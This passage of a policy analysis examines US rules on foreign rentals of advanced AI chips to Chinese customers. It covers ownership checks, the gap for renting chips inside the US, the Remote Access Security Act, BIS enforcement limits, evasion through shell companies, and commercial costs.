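Both would make commercial sense. Checking the ownership of every customer at a foreign data centre is slow, and a manufacturer that makes a mistake could lose its right to export. Refusing to supply the data centre at all is much simpler. Banks similarly close the accounts of an entire type of business instead of examining each one. The result can be stricter than the law, since a cloud provider that rents 50 H100s to a Chinese university is far below the threshold but may still lose its supplier.

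A quota is cruder than an ownership check, because a data centre that had to sell half its capacity to non-Chinese customers could still rent the other half to Alibaba. On a site with 10,000 H100s, that half would be more than six times the threshold. The quota would also give the operator a reason to accept a customer's claim that it isn't Chinese.

### Chips inside the United States

The new licence is required when a chip leaves the US, or when a chip already abroad is transferred or put to a different use. If a Chinese company rents an H100 in Virginia, the chip stays in the US, so the November rule doesn't cover the rental. If large Chinese customers lose access to chips in Malaysia, some could try to rent them in the US.

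Congress has been considering a bill that would deal with this, the Remote Access Security Act. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled technology through the internet or the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026. It then still needed Senate passage and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republicans and two Democrats are sponsoring a Senate version, but the bill does not seem to have become law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* expects that carrying it out would require more know-your-customer checks.

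The act would also give export controls a firmer legal basis abroad, because BIS could regulate the rental directly, without needing a chip sale, transfer or change of use that it can license.

The more modest Cloud Security Act of June 2026 would let providers voluntarily report suspicions about customers. Banks have to file such reports, and the Bank Secrecy Act's early years suggest that compliance is poor even with a legal duty if nobody enforces it. Voluntary reporting would mostly help providers that already want to cooperate. A provider that earns $1.4 million a month from a suspicious customer has little reason to report that customer.

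The gap inside the US is less dangerous than it first appears because American providers are subject to American courts. Investigators can demand their records and order them to preserve evidence, which is much slower with a company in Jakarta. But investigators must first suspect a customer, and without an identity rule the provider may not have recorded who owns that customer.

### Can the government enforce it?

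Bureaucracy Times asks whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule and how anyone will measure success. The Megaspeed case gives some reason for doubt. Commerce became suspicious in 2024, but the company stayed off the blacklist until late 2026. Some delay is reasonable, since investigators must gather evidence before anyone is punished, but a Chinese customer that gets two years of computing before the government acts may have trained several models.

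On-site inspections would help against smuggling, because an inspector can count the servers. They would help less against remote access, because the servers may all be in the right building while the people using them are in Hangzhou. To detect that, the inspector also needs contracts, payment records and connection logs.

BIS has a manageable number of places to check, because a data centre needs hundreds of advanced accelerators to exceed the threshold. Such sites also use a lot of power and buy from a few manufacturers. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This threat gives Singapore or Malaysia a reason to inspect local data centres, which they could do more easily than US agents can, but it may also annoy governments whose help the US needs.

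Shell companies are a bigger problem. A new company was receiving Aeza's internet addresses within a day of the sanctions on Aeza, and a blacklisted cloud company could try something similar. Moving 30,000 accelerators to a new owner would leave more of a trail, because leases, power contracts and maintenance agreements would all change at once. Customers can use new shell companies more easily because they rent and have no hardware to move, so the ultimate-parent test only works if someone keeps checking after the customer's first answer.

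A Chinese company could also split its work between several unrelated providers and stay below the threshold at each. Splitting the work would slow a training run but hardly affect running finished models. Closing this gap would require providers to report customers' totals to BIS, or to one another.

### Lost business and Chinese chips

InternetUA cites an earlier Reuters report that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other contractors for computing in the region. Some of that money would have ended up with Nvidia and American server makers. Data centres in the five countries may face delays even when their customers have nothing to do with China, which would give US-owned clouds an advantage over local ones.

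Reports of unsold servers in late 2026 have weakened one defence of the rule, that other customers would rent whatever Chinese customers gave up. That defence was convincing early in the year, when accelerators were scarce. A data centre that borrowed money on the basis of one huge Chinese contract may not survive losing it.

Egan and Heim earlier objected that cutting off cloud access would push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. A Chinese lab that rents Nvidia chips keeps writing software for them, and its rent helps pay for Nvidia's next generation. If the lab has to move to Chinese accelerators, their makers gain revenue and a demanding customer who finds faults in the chips. The usual reply is that China wants its own chip industry anyway, so rentals just give its labs better hardware in the meantime. Both effects are probably real. The rule makes most sense if the next few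 years of AI development matter more than who dominates the chip market later.

US policy on direct sales makes the reasoning behind the rental rule harder to follow. The January 2026 rule moved applications to sell chips like the H200 to customers in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if the seller meets certain conditions. Large rentals abroad now get case-by-case review too. But the US can't take back an H200 once it is in China, while a data centre in Malaysia can disconnect a Chinese customer the same day. If officials approve many direct sales and refuse most rentals, they will be favouring access that is harder to withdraw.
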